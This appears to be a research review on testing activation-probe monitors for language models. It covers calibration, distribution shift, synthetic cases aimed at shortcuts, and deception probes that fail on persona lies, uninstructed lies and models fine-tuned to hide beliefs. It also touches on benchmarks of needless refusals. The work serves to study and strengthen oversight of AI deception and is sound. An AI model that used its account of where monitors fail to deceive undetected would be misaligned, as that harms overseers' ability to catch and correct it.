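Expected calibration error measures how far off an operator would be in reading a probe's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability that an answer is correct. It groups the predictions into bands by score, finds the gap between the average score in each band and the share of answers that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. If a probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.9 and 60 are correct, the error is 0.3.

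The mean error across the 16 combinations of model and style was 0.341. Platt scaling, which passes the raw scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible series of steps, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it had too few examples. Only one of the 16 combinations had an error below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration.

Mishra and colleagues also found the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for each style. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on patient questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial questions. They take this to mean that a change of style alters the scale of the scores but not their ranking.

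The warning to operators is sound, but the numbers overstate how much the threshold moves. Each style had its own best layer, and each layer has its own probe, so the four thresholds may come from different probes. Most of the lost accuracy came from worse ranking, which a better threshold can't fix. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Llama's probe was 74.0% accurate on textbook questions and 59.5% on clinical notes. Choosing the best threshold for clinical notes with hindsight raised that to only 65.0%.

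### A test with no real text

Rewriting a real question always leaves some doubt about whether its label is still correct. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) avoids this doubt with a task that a program generates from scratch. Each prompt lists eight noun-action pairs, written like "pilot: paint", followed by 64 random tokens and one of the nouns. The model has to complete the prompt with the action paired with that noun. The program draws new pairs every time, so the model can't know the answer from its training.

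A probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the right action. The monitor's score is the probe's confidence c if this prediction agrees with the model's answer, and −c if it disagrees. A low score suggests that the model is wrong. Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did; its AUROC was 0.079 higher on average. The researchers fitted the probe on 200 prompts, chose the layer on another 200 and reported results on a third set of 200, which avoids the layer problem in the medical study.

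Ravulapalli and colleagues also extended the matched pair to a set of eight questions by keeping the list of words fixed and asking about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the noun in the question and picked any action from the list, or always the last one, would be right one time in eight. The probes beat that rate by 37 percentage points on average, so they must have used the noun.

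For six models, the researchers then froze the probe and changed the words, the filler text or the "interference load", separately and in combination. The table shows how much higher the monitor's AUROC was, on average, than that of the model's own confidence.

| What changed | Mean advantage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.120 |
| Nouns and actions | 0.110 |
| Filler text | 0.104 |
| Interference load | 0.086 |
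| Nouns, actions and filler text | 0.074 |
| Interference load and filler text | 0.073 |

Load seems to matter most, and two changes seem to hurt more than one, much as Jeon and colleagues found for images, though the second pattern comes mostly from one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Its advantage fell from 0.018 to −0.149 when load and filler changed together. For the other five models, the average advantage was higher with both changes (0.118) than with the change of load alone (0.086).

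It is odd that the probe's advantage over the model's confidence grows as the task gets harder, but the measure may be responsible. The advantage is the difference between two AUROCs. If both fall but the AUROC for confidence falls more, the advantage grows even though the probe has got worse. Replications should report the two AUROCs separately.

Such tightly controlled tasks, like matching the subject "pilots" with its verb, are unlike what people use language models for. One compromise is to make the same edits to real and artificial text. *DeVisE*, by Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, changes a patient's age, gender, ethnicity or vital signs one at a time, both in real intensive care notes and in notes built from a template. It tests the behaviour of models rather than probes, but the design would suit either. If an edit lowers a probe's score on the template notes but not on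 the real ones, the template is a poor guide to the effect of that edit.

### From one change to a scale

A tester can raise load in steps, unlike vocabulary, which is either old or new. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested only one new level of load in this experiment. A graded shift would use, say, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 pairs, with the same probe and threshold throughout. The results could support a claim such as "the probe misses fewer than 10% of errors with up to 16 pairs". They would also show whether performance falls gradually or drops sharply at some point, which a single harder test can't show.

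Each step has to change only one quantity. Adding pairs lengthens the prompt and gives the model more wrong answers to choose from. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that earlier studies of long inputs often confused these two effects, and finds that when models retrieve a fact, competing statements cause most of the drop in performance as inputs get longer. In the word-pair task, a tester could separate the effects with two scales. One would add pairs and remove as many filler tokens as the pairs add, and the other would keep eight pairs and lengthen the filler.

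Real text can also be altered in graded steps. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added one to five typos to true and false statements and, in a separate series, inserted stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. On one set of simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the text became more unusual. As the researchers acknowledge, few users put a comma in the middle of every word, so these graded changes are useful for finding where performance starts to fall, but not for predicting errors in use.

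Haller and colleagues trained a new probe at every grade, much as Stacey and colleagues did for each distribution. A developer who has already deployed a probe needs to test a single probe, trained on clean text and then frozen, at every grade. The two experiments can give opposite results. The trained probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negated statements, but when Haller and colleagues fitted new probes to such statements, the AUROC did not fall. Running both experiments at every grade takes little extra work, because they can use the same recorded activations, and shows the developer at which grades retraining would help.

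## Writing synthetic cases that target suspected shortcuts

Adding typos or changing a text's style tests how well a probe handles changes expected in use. A tester may instead suspect that the probe has learned a particular shortcut. The shortcut and the label usually agree in ordinary data, so a probe can score well by tracking either one. The tester can find out which one it tracks by writing cases in which they disagree.

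McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote such cases in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models only checked whether the first sentence contained all the words of the second. A model using that rule would correctly judge that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly judge that it follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

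The rule gave the right answer for 89% of the training examples to which it applied (2,158 of 2,419), so training did little to discourage it. McCoy and colleagues tested this rule and two narrower versions of it on 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, with the rule right in half of the pairs. All four models were almost always correct when the rule was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

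### Filling in all four cells

The same method works for a probe. If a tester suspects that a probe for dangerous requests relies on alarming words, the test needs four kinds of requests.

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | "How can I kill a person?" | "How do I read my neighbour's email without her knowing?" |
| Harmless | "How can I kill a Python process?" | "How can I restart a Python process?" |

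A probe that relies only on the words will flag the first column and pass the second. The two cells where words and label agree serve as a control. If the probe also fails on those, the cause is probably something else about the test, such as odd phrasing.

Real data may already contain some of the cases where words and label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first collects real examples that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. If a probe flags 30% of harmless messages containing "attack" and 2% of other harmless messages, new cases are worth writing. The real messages alone can't show whether the word itself causes the difference, because those containing it also differ from the rest in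 subject and length.

Devbunova found that probes for recognising tests relied on exam layout, and used examples of all four combinations of layout (exam or conversation) and label (test or chat). The standard probe failed when layout and label disagreed. It wrongly flagged 94.5% of the chat prompts rewritten as exam questions and missed every test item written as conversation. A probe trained on all four combinations wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten chat prompts and missed none of the conversational test items.

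The improvement is less conclusive than the failure. All the chat prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection, and all the test items came from others. The second probe was trained and tested on items from the same collections, so it could have learned to recognise each item's source. The conversational "tests" were only the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning dataset, and those lines may contain nothing that marks them as tests.

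### When the AUROC falls below 0.5

A probe can do worse than chance on cases like these. An AUROC of 0.1 means that positives usually score below negatives, and multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.9. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore a sign that the probe has picked up something related to the label, but that the relation is reversed on this test.

A probe that uses only the shortcut scores about 0.5 if the shortcut is equally common among positive and negative cases, and about 0 if every negative case has it and no positive case does. Probes that combine the shortcut with the real property score in between.

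*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how easily a reversed ranking can be mistaken for evidence that a model has learned to hide the truth from a probe. Its experiments use a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Gemma-2-9B was trained to play this game, and a probe for the true value was then trained only on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means it ranked the two values almost perfectly in reverse.

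But with allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so the training data could not determine which of them the probe learned. With rivals they are always opposites, so the AUROCs for any set of scores against the two labels must add up to 1, and the probe that scored 0.006 for the truth scored 0.994 for the required answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples and may have been detecting a copy of the value stated in the prompt, but the activations clearly still contained the information.

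Reversing the first probe's scores would not have repaired it, because the ranking would then have been wrong for allies.

### Lies in eight writing styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Probes trained on these answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out questions.

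The two instructions might also have changed the tone of the answers, which would give the probe a shortcut. Kumar therefore added the same style instruction to both, such as to answer like a pirate, a five-year-old or Shakespeare. Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B.

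Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data, but the 27B probes also used different layers in the two experiments.

| Training data for the 27B probe | Layer | Mean AUROC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
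| Neutral answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Neutral answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came from changing the layer, before the probe was trained on any styled answers. The neutral data gave little basis for choosing layer 34, since every layer beyond the first third of the network had an AUROC above 0.996 on it. A developer should therefore include several styles in the validation data used to choose the layer, as well as in the training data.

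### The instruction or the lie?

Kumar's data accidentally included another useful set of cases. Depending on the model, 29–41% of responses given under the instruction to lie still contained the correct answer. For example, when asked which mammal builds a lodge to spend the winter in, the 4B model praised the beaver's lodges. These cases have the instruction to deceive but no false answer.

The probes scored these failed lies just like successful ones. AUROC was 0.999 on failed lies and 0.998 on successful ones for the 4B model, and 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27B model. The scores seem to depend on the instruction, not on what the model then wrote. Consistent with this, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70.6% of the variation in such probes' performance to the instructions used in training.

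In the cases that worry developers most, a deployed model deceives its user without being told to. A probe that detects instructions to deceive may miss these cases. When there is such an instruction, an operator with access to the prompt can find it without a probe.

Kumar also considers a more favourable reading, in which the probe detects an intention to deceive. A model that tries to lie and fails would still have that intention, and a monitor would be right to flag it. Failed lies can't distinguish the two readings because the model is following an instruction in all of them, and there are no cases of deception without one.

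*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) filled that cell for Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, and others only described a situation that gave it a reason to. A language model classified the uninstructed responses as honest or deceptive.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on uninstructed deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
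| Uninstructed deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on instructed deception did worse on uninstructed deception, but still far better than chance, so it had learned more than the presence of an instruction. The 0.918 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from several combinations of token positions. Probes trained on instructed examples to also identify the kind of deception transferred badly, recognising only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. These results cover a single model, but they suggest that a developer who can build only one training set should collect examples of uninstructed deception.

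### Personas who deny the facts

A model can also say false things because it is playing a part. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character, for a total of 8,916 responses across the three models. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Playing a part is arguably not lying, but a user would receive the same false claim either way.

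In this first version, the prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt, so a probe can't separate them by detecting the persona. The false answer is now also the more likely one and the one that complies with the prompt's instructions, so a probe that treats likely or compliant answers as true will rank it above the true answer.

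Three smaller tests reverse one suspected shortcut each:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees earlier rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earned points and it usually gave them, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt leaves open whether Nora's reply will reflect this belief.
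- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Other cases demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket is no clue.

The researchers tested eight published detectors and a chat-adapted version of one of them. The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of these and for the researchers' own new probe.

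| Training data | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
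| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the true and false answers follow separate prompts, all of these probes look usable. When both follow the persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe drops to 0.328. This may partly have been because the model did not write the true answers under that prompt. To check, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answers are out of place instead. The probe then scored 0.991, so moving answers between prompts does not in itself cause the failure.

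Compliance was the most common shortcut. On Llama, only one earlier detector scored above 0.5 on the compliance test. It was built from a model's answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?", and its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better on their data. It scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on the persona's belief and 0.196 on the personas with separate prompts, which shows that the correct sign for a direction can change between datasets.

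The new probe was trained on true and false statements plus questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", asked under an instruction to always answer "No". The training data labels "Yes" as the true answer, although it disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this training makes the probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. However, the new probe did not always score highest on the persona tests. On Gemma 3 27B with the same prompt, it scored 0.900, while the probe trained on true and false replies to that prompt scored 0.934.

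The shortcut tests only partly explain the failures on personas. The probe trained on paired replies did worst of all on compliance, at 0.032, yet scored 0.901 on personas where obeying the prompt meant saying something false. Obeying a rule about brackets may affect the activations quite differently from staying in character. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three shortcut tests but only 0.171 on the personas with the same prompt, so it must rely on something that none of those tests covers.

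A shortcut can also be specific to one model. The same paired replies produced a score on compliance of 0.032 for Llama and 0.989 for Gemma 3. The tests therefore need to be repeated on the model the probe will monitor.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The obvious shortcut to suspect in probes that detect harmful requests is vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) mainly tests whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model, but it also compares probes with classifiers that use only the text. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that includes the two questions about killing in the table above. Because both classes contain the same alarming words, a probe cannot do well on XSTest just by detecting them. Tsatsos also tested each probe on types of prompt absent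 from its training data.

The second test set came from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures unnecessary refusals. It contained 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts. The lead in the table is the probe's AUROC minus that of the best text-only classifier, which scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench.

| Model | AUROC on XSTest | Lead | AUROC on OR-Bench | Lead | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
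|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Testing only on ordinary negatives would not have revealed this, because the same probes flagged at most 3% of 500 everyday instructions and separated toxic prompts from them with an AUROC of at least 0.944.

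The false alarm rates depend on OR-Bench's labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process, and some prompts labeled harmless may deserve a flag. Tsatsos did not train a probe on OR-Bench, so the activations may separate the benchmark's two classes better than these probes do.

XSTest and OR-Bench keep the alarming words and remove the harm. Wang and colleagues removed the words too, by having GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of malicious requests, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten requests, so the phrasing of a request could trigger a flag by itself. After GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions of two collections, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Vocabulary and phrasing were separate shortcuts, and testing for one would not have revealed the other.

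### Choosing a fair text-only baseline

A text-only baseline takes less work than a set of targeted synthetic cases, so a tester can run it first. If a classifier that only counts words does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond word use. Wang and colleagues found that simple classifiers based on words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the random splits where their probes exceeded 98%. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words, so targeted cases are still needed.

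Probes must be compared with a strong baseline. On XSTest, Tsatsos's baseline classifier scored 0.679 when it counted single words and 0.728 when it counted sequences of three to five characters. Reporting only the single-word score would have increased every probe's lead by about 0.05.

A text-only baseline also has to be given the same text as the model. Kumar's baseline scored between 0.48 and 0.56, and the probes' lead over it grew from 0.442 for the smallest model to 0.522 for the largest. Kumar takes this growth as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text. But a classifier given the instructions could have separated the two classes perfectly, so the baseline evidently received only the answers. The probes used activations from a model that had received both the instructions and the answers. Some of their lead, perhaps most of it, may reflect this difference.

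Baselines that use other easily computed signals can be harder to beat than text baselines. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict where a model is susceptible to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word-frequency baseline's. Its lead over a classifier based on the model's own uncertainty was only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141).

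*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) measures what a probe adds to an existing text classifier by giving the classifier the probe's score as an extra feature. This raised the AUROC by between 0.034 and 0.041, a modest but reliable gain.

### The objection that such cases are unnatural

A probe might fail on many such synthetic cases and still work well in use, because people rarely write inputs like them. Few people will ask a model to play Nora, and hardly anyone would write "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", one of McCoy and colleagues' test sentences.

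Synthetic cases show what a probe relies on, but to estimate how often it will fail, a tester also needs to know how common such cases are in real traffic. Suppose a probe flags 35% of harmless requests that sound harmful. If one harmless request in 1,000 sounds harmful, these flags add 0.035 percentage points to the false positive rate. At a security company where one in ten does, they add 3.5 points. Some cases that look contrived are also ordinary. Operators do ask models to adopt personas and styles, and any user could have asked the question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, which the high-stakes probe misclassified.

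A more serious worry is that the failure comes from the strangeness of the cases rather than from the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues guarded against this by writing equally stilted sentences in which the suspected rule gave the right answer, and the models handled those almost perfectly. They also combined only nouns and verbs that made plausible sentences, and chose verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in training in the relevant constructions. Someone testing probes can do the same by making all four cells equally odd, as Kumar did by putting both honest and deceptive answers into pirate speech.

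Once a test has exposed a shortcut, the tester can add similar cases to the training data. McCoy and colleagues found that this reduced the failures, but a model might fit the added cases and still keep the shortcut. In their original training data, 261 examples contradicted the word rule, and 133 of these had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second. A model could fit those 133 by learning a special rule about negation and keep using the word rule for everything else. The added cases should therefore contradict the shortcut in many different ways, and the tester should keep some of those ways out of training for the next test.

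## Checking whether synthetic data stands in for real data

A test case written to expose a shortcut can be useful even if no user would type it. Synthetic data that replaces unavailable real data must meet a higher standard, because scores on it have to predict scores on real inputs. Several faults can make that prediction unreliable, and most are easy to check for.

### Faults to look for

Every generator has biases in length, phrasing and judgement. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares generated search queries and relevance ratings with human ones. The generated queries were longer and the generated ratings higher, and the synthetic tests often overrated search systems built on language models. A tester can look for such biases by training a probe on one generator's text and testing it on text that other generators wrote from the same instructions.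 *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) uses this round-robin test to choose a generator when there is no human test data. Of the measures it compares, only the round-robin score correlated positively with results on human data. If a probe scores 0.98 on its own generator's text and 0.85 on the others', the generator's biases probably account for much of the difference. A small drop is less informative, because the generators may share a bias.

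Synthetic data may lack some kinds of input altogether. Asking a generator for a kind of conversation does not guarantee that it will write one, so the tester has to sort the output by kind and count it. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Ankush Checkervarty asked four generators for six kinds of conversation in turn, and sorting the results showed that one kind had only one to eight positive examples. To find kinds that nobody listed, the tester can sort a sample of real inputs into the same categories and read whatever fits none of them. This needs no labels, so even a developer with no confirmed positives can do it.

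A second person or model should label the examples without seeing the intended labels, and the tester should count disagreements separately for positives and negatives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a language model check the answer key used to label responses to hazardous multiple-choice questions as lies or honest. The model disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a reversed label, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.77. The real limit is probably higher, because a model that contradicts its own belief is lying even if that belief is mistaken.

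Synthetic text may also be something the monitored model would never have produced. This does the most harm when authorship correlates with the label, because the probe can then use authorship as a shortcut. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in its training data by adding responses a model did not write wherever it uses that model's own responses. For a test set, the tester can have the monitored model answer the same prompts and then compare the probe's scores on the two sets of answers within each label.

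These checks don't remove the need for some real data. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) ranks five language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The synthetic and human tests often ranked the models differently, sometimes in reverse order. A more direct check is to take the same measurement on generated data and on a smaller real sample, as Checkervarty did.

### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

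Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations in total, and each set covers one kind of conversation. The instruction-following sets include one of needless refusals and one of replies that repeat an earlier answer instead of addressing the new question. The four high-stakes sets come from McKenzie and colleagues' study.

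Probes trained on conversations from the test sources reached a mean AUROC of about 0.98 for each concept. The activations therefore contained the information, so a lower score after training on generated data suggests a fault in that data. The instruction probes averaged 0.71 when trained on 590 conversations generated from prompts that described only the concept, and 0.84 when the prompts also listed the kinds of conversation in the test. Adding this list raised the average for the high-stakes probes from 0.88 to 0.93 but left the average for the harmful-reply probes at 0.89.

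The concepts also needed different amounts of data. Checkervarty measured this by the half-gain size, the number of training samples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 samples for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes and 164 for the instruction probes. Most of the difference arose because examples of one kind of instruction failure teach a probe little about another kind. Two numbers measure how well one kind substitutes for another:

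- **T, the transfer score**, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds from the same source.
- **R, the sample multiplier**, is the half-gain size with a mixture of all kinds, divided by the half-gain size with only the kind under test.

Suppose there are K kinds in equal numbers. If any kind will do, T is 1 and R is 1. If only the kind under test helps, T is 0.5, and R is K because just one sample in K is useful. A straight line between these two points gives an estimate of R that needs no learning curves:

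R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Instruction-following has six kinds, and T was 0.59 on real samples, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. The measured value was 4.7. A probe needed about 17 real samples of a single kind to reach half its gain, so a developer would expect to need about 87 samples of the mixture (17 × 5.1). The measured median was 75.

On generated samples, the same calculation gives too low an estimate. T was 0.80, which gives an R of 3.0, and a single kind needed 11 samples. The developer would therefore expect to need 33 samples of the mixture, but the measured median was 117.

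| Concept | Kinds | T, generated | T, real | R, generated (estimated / measured) | R, real (estimated / measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Instruction followed | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 3.0 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 4.7 |

The generated data overstated transfer for every concept, by 0.11 to 0.21, but ranked the three concepts correctly. A developer could use it to decide which of several probes needs the most varied training data, but not to guarantee that a probe will work on a new kind of conversation.

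The overstatement seems to come from testing on generated samples. When Checkervarty scored the probes on the 14 test sets instead, those trained on generated samples had median AUROCs of 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66 for the three concepts in the table's order, and those trained on real samples had 0.87, 0.74 and 0.63. The two kinds of training data transferred about equally well, except for high-stakes situations. One generator wrote every kind of sample in each generated set, so patterns in its output may have made positives of one kind resemble positives of another. Testing on samples from a second generator would show whether this is the reason.

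Results for individual kinds were much less dependable than the order of the concepts. When the refusal examples were removed from training, the probe kept 85% of its gain on the refusal test with real data but only 39% with generated data. The estimate of R was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 real sets and 8 of the 13 generated ones. In the worst case, the estimate was 3.1 and the measured value was 32.

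### Why more of the same didn't help

With real samples of the same kind as the test set, every probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. With generated samples of the same kind, the fitted learning curves levelled off at medians of 0.95 for high-stakes situations, 0.96 for harmful replies and 0.84 for instruction-following. Checkervarty concludes that more generated samples of the same kind do not close this gap. The curves stop at 80 samples, so these levels are partly extrapolated, but results from larger sets written for a single test support this conclusion. With up to 540 samples written for one of the harmful-reply tests, the curve levelled off at only 0.69.

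The level did rise, to between 0.87 and 0.92, when a language model wrote better generation prompts after reading samples from that test set. Across the six sets on which Checkervarty tried this, the level rose by up to 0.23 and the number of samples needed hardly changed. A developer with a few real examples should therefore use them to improve the prompt before generating more data with the old one.

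Some of the gap may come from a flaw in the real data. In that harmful-reply test, the harmful conversations came from deliberate attempts to provoke a chatbot, and the harmless ones came from another collection. A probe trained on real samples could have learned to tell the collections apart, using differences that generated data would probably not reproduce. "Real" also only loosely describes some of the other sets, which include templated refusals and replies paraphrased by a model. The study shows how well generated data replaces samples from these test sources, but real traffic could differ from both more than they differ from each other.

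### Deception probes on staged scenarios

Nobody can run this comparison for deception, because there are hardly any confirmed real cases. Researchers have to create the positive examples themselves, and their results vary greatly with how they create them.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports some of the best early results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-plays. They then tested the probes on more complex scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading, pretended to lack dangerous knowledge or played a dishonest car salesman, and found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. These scenarios have little in common with one-line facts, so the probe trained on facts had learned something that transfers. It may have partly learned to detect the topic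 of deception, since it sometimes fired on text that only discussed deception. Such probes can also respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to the lie.

The finding that the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses is less reliable than the AUROC. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from ordinary chat, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. When they reset the threshold to flag 1% of whole ordinary responses, the true positive rate on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. A tester can catch this kind of mistake by counting how many responses the probe flags in a fresh ordinary set.

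### Liars' Bench and its follow-up

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on more types of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the open models under test. Probes trained on contrasting instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

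In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried to improve the training data by adding 1,000 synthetic examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They tested probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four of the datasets. The table shows the AUROC of a simple linear probe at two depths in the model, and of a ceiling probe trained on half of each test set.

| What the model lies about | Probe, 20% depth | Probe, 66% depth | Ceiling, 66% depth |
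|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The ceiling probe read different tokens, those at the end of a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is not exact. But another probe that read the same tokens and was trained on the synthetic examples scored only 0.12 on the last dataset. Training on all three types of lie together was not the best choice on any of the four datasets. Moustafa and colleagues partly attribute the reversed rankings to differences between their synthetic training data and the benchmark's scenarios.

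They also conclude that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation would be that the probe treats any denial of knowledge as a sign of honesty. In the Llama version of the last dataset, the model denies knowing the answer in 125 of the 139 lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that sorting the replies by whether they deny knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Counting every denial as honest would reverse that ranking and give 0.084, close to the 0.12 that the benchmark's own probe scored for Llama. The result also depends on the layer. A probe trained in the same way at Llama's middle layer ranked these lies well, although it still caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

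To remove wording as a clue, Al Zami and colleagues selected 78 lies and 112 honest replies whose entire text was "I do not know the answer." On these replies, directions built from Llama's deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions. A direction built by comparing questions that a model can answer with questions that nobody can answer separated such lies from honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested detected half of the lies on any model.

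### Does a trained liar know the truth?

Some of the lies in these tests come from models that researchers fine-tuned to deceive. Such a model may have learned only to give a certain reply, in which case the label "lie" is wrong. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly hid.

In one check, Cooney and colleagues test whether a model acts on the belief in an unrelated task. A model trained to hide that it knows the user is a woman should still use feminine endings when it translates her sentence "I was very pleased" into French. Two models they fine-tuned from Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended gender in 78% of such tests on average. An earlier model, meant to believe that the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

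They trained 13 models to hide a belief or goal and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed it. Even with these better labels, a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median AUROC of only 0.75 on these models, compared with 0.91 on lies told under instruction. It also did badly when an unmodified model received the secret about gender in its prompt, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. A new probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", did well on the prompted version but not on the fine-tuned one.

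### Training on the model's own lies

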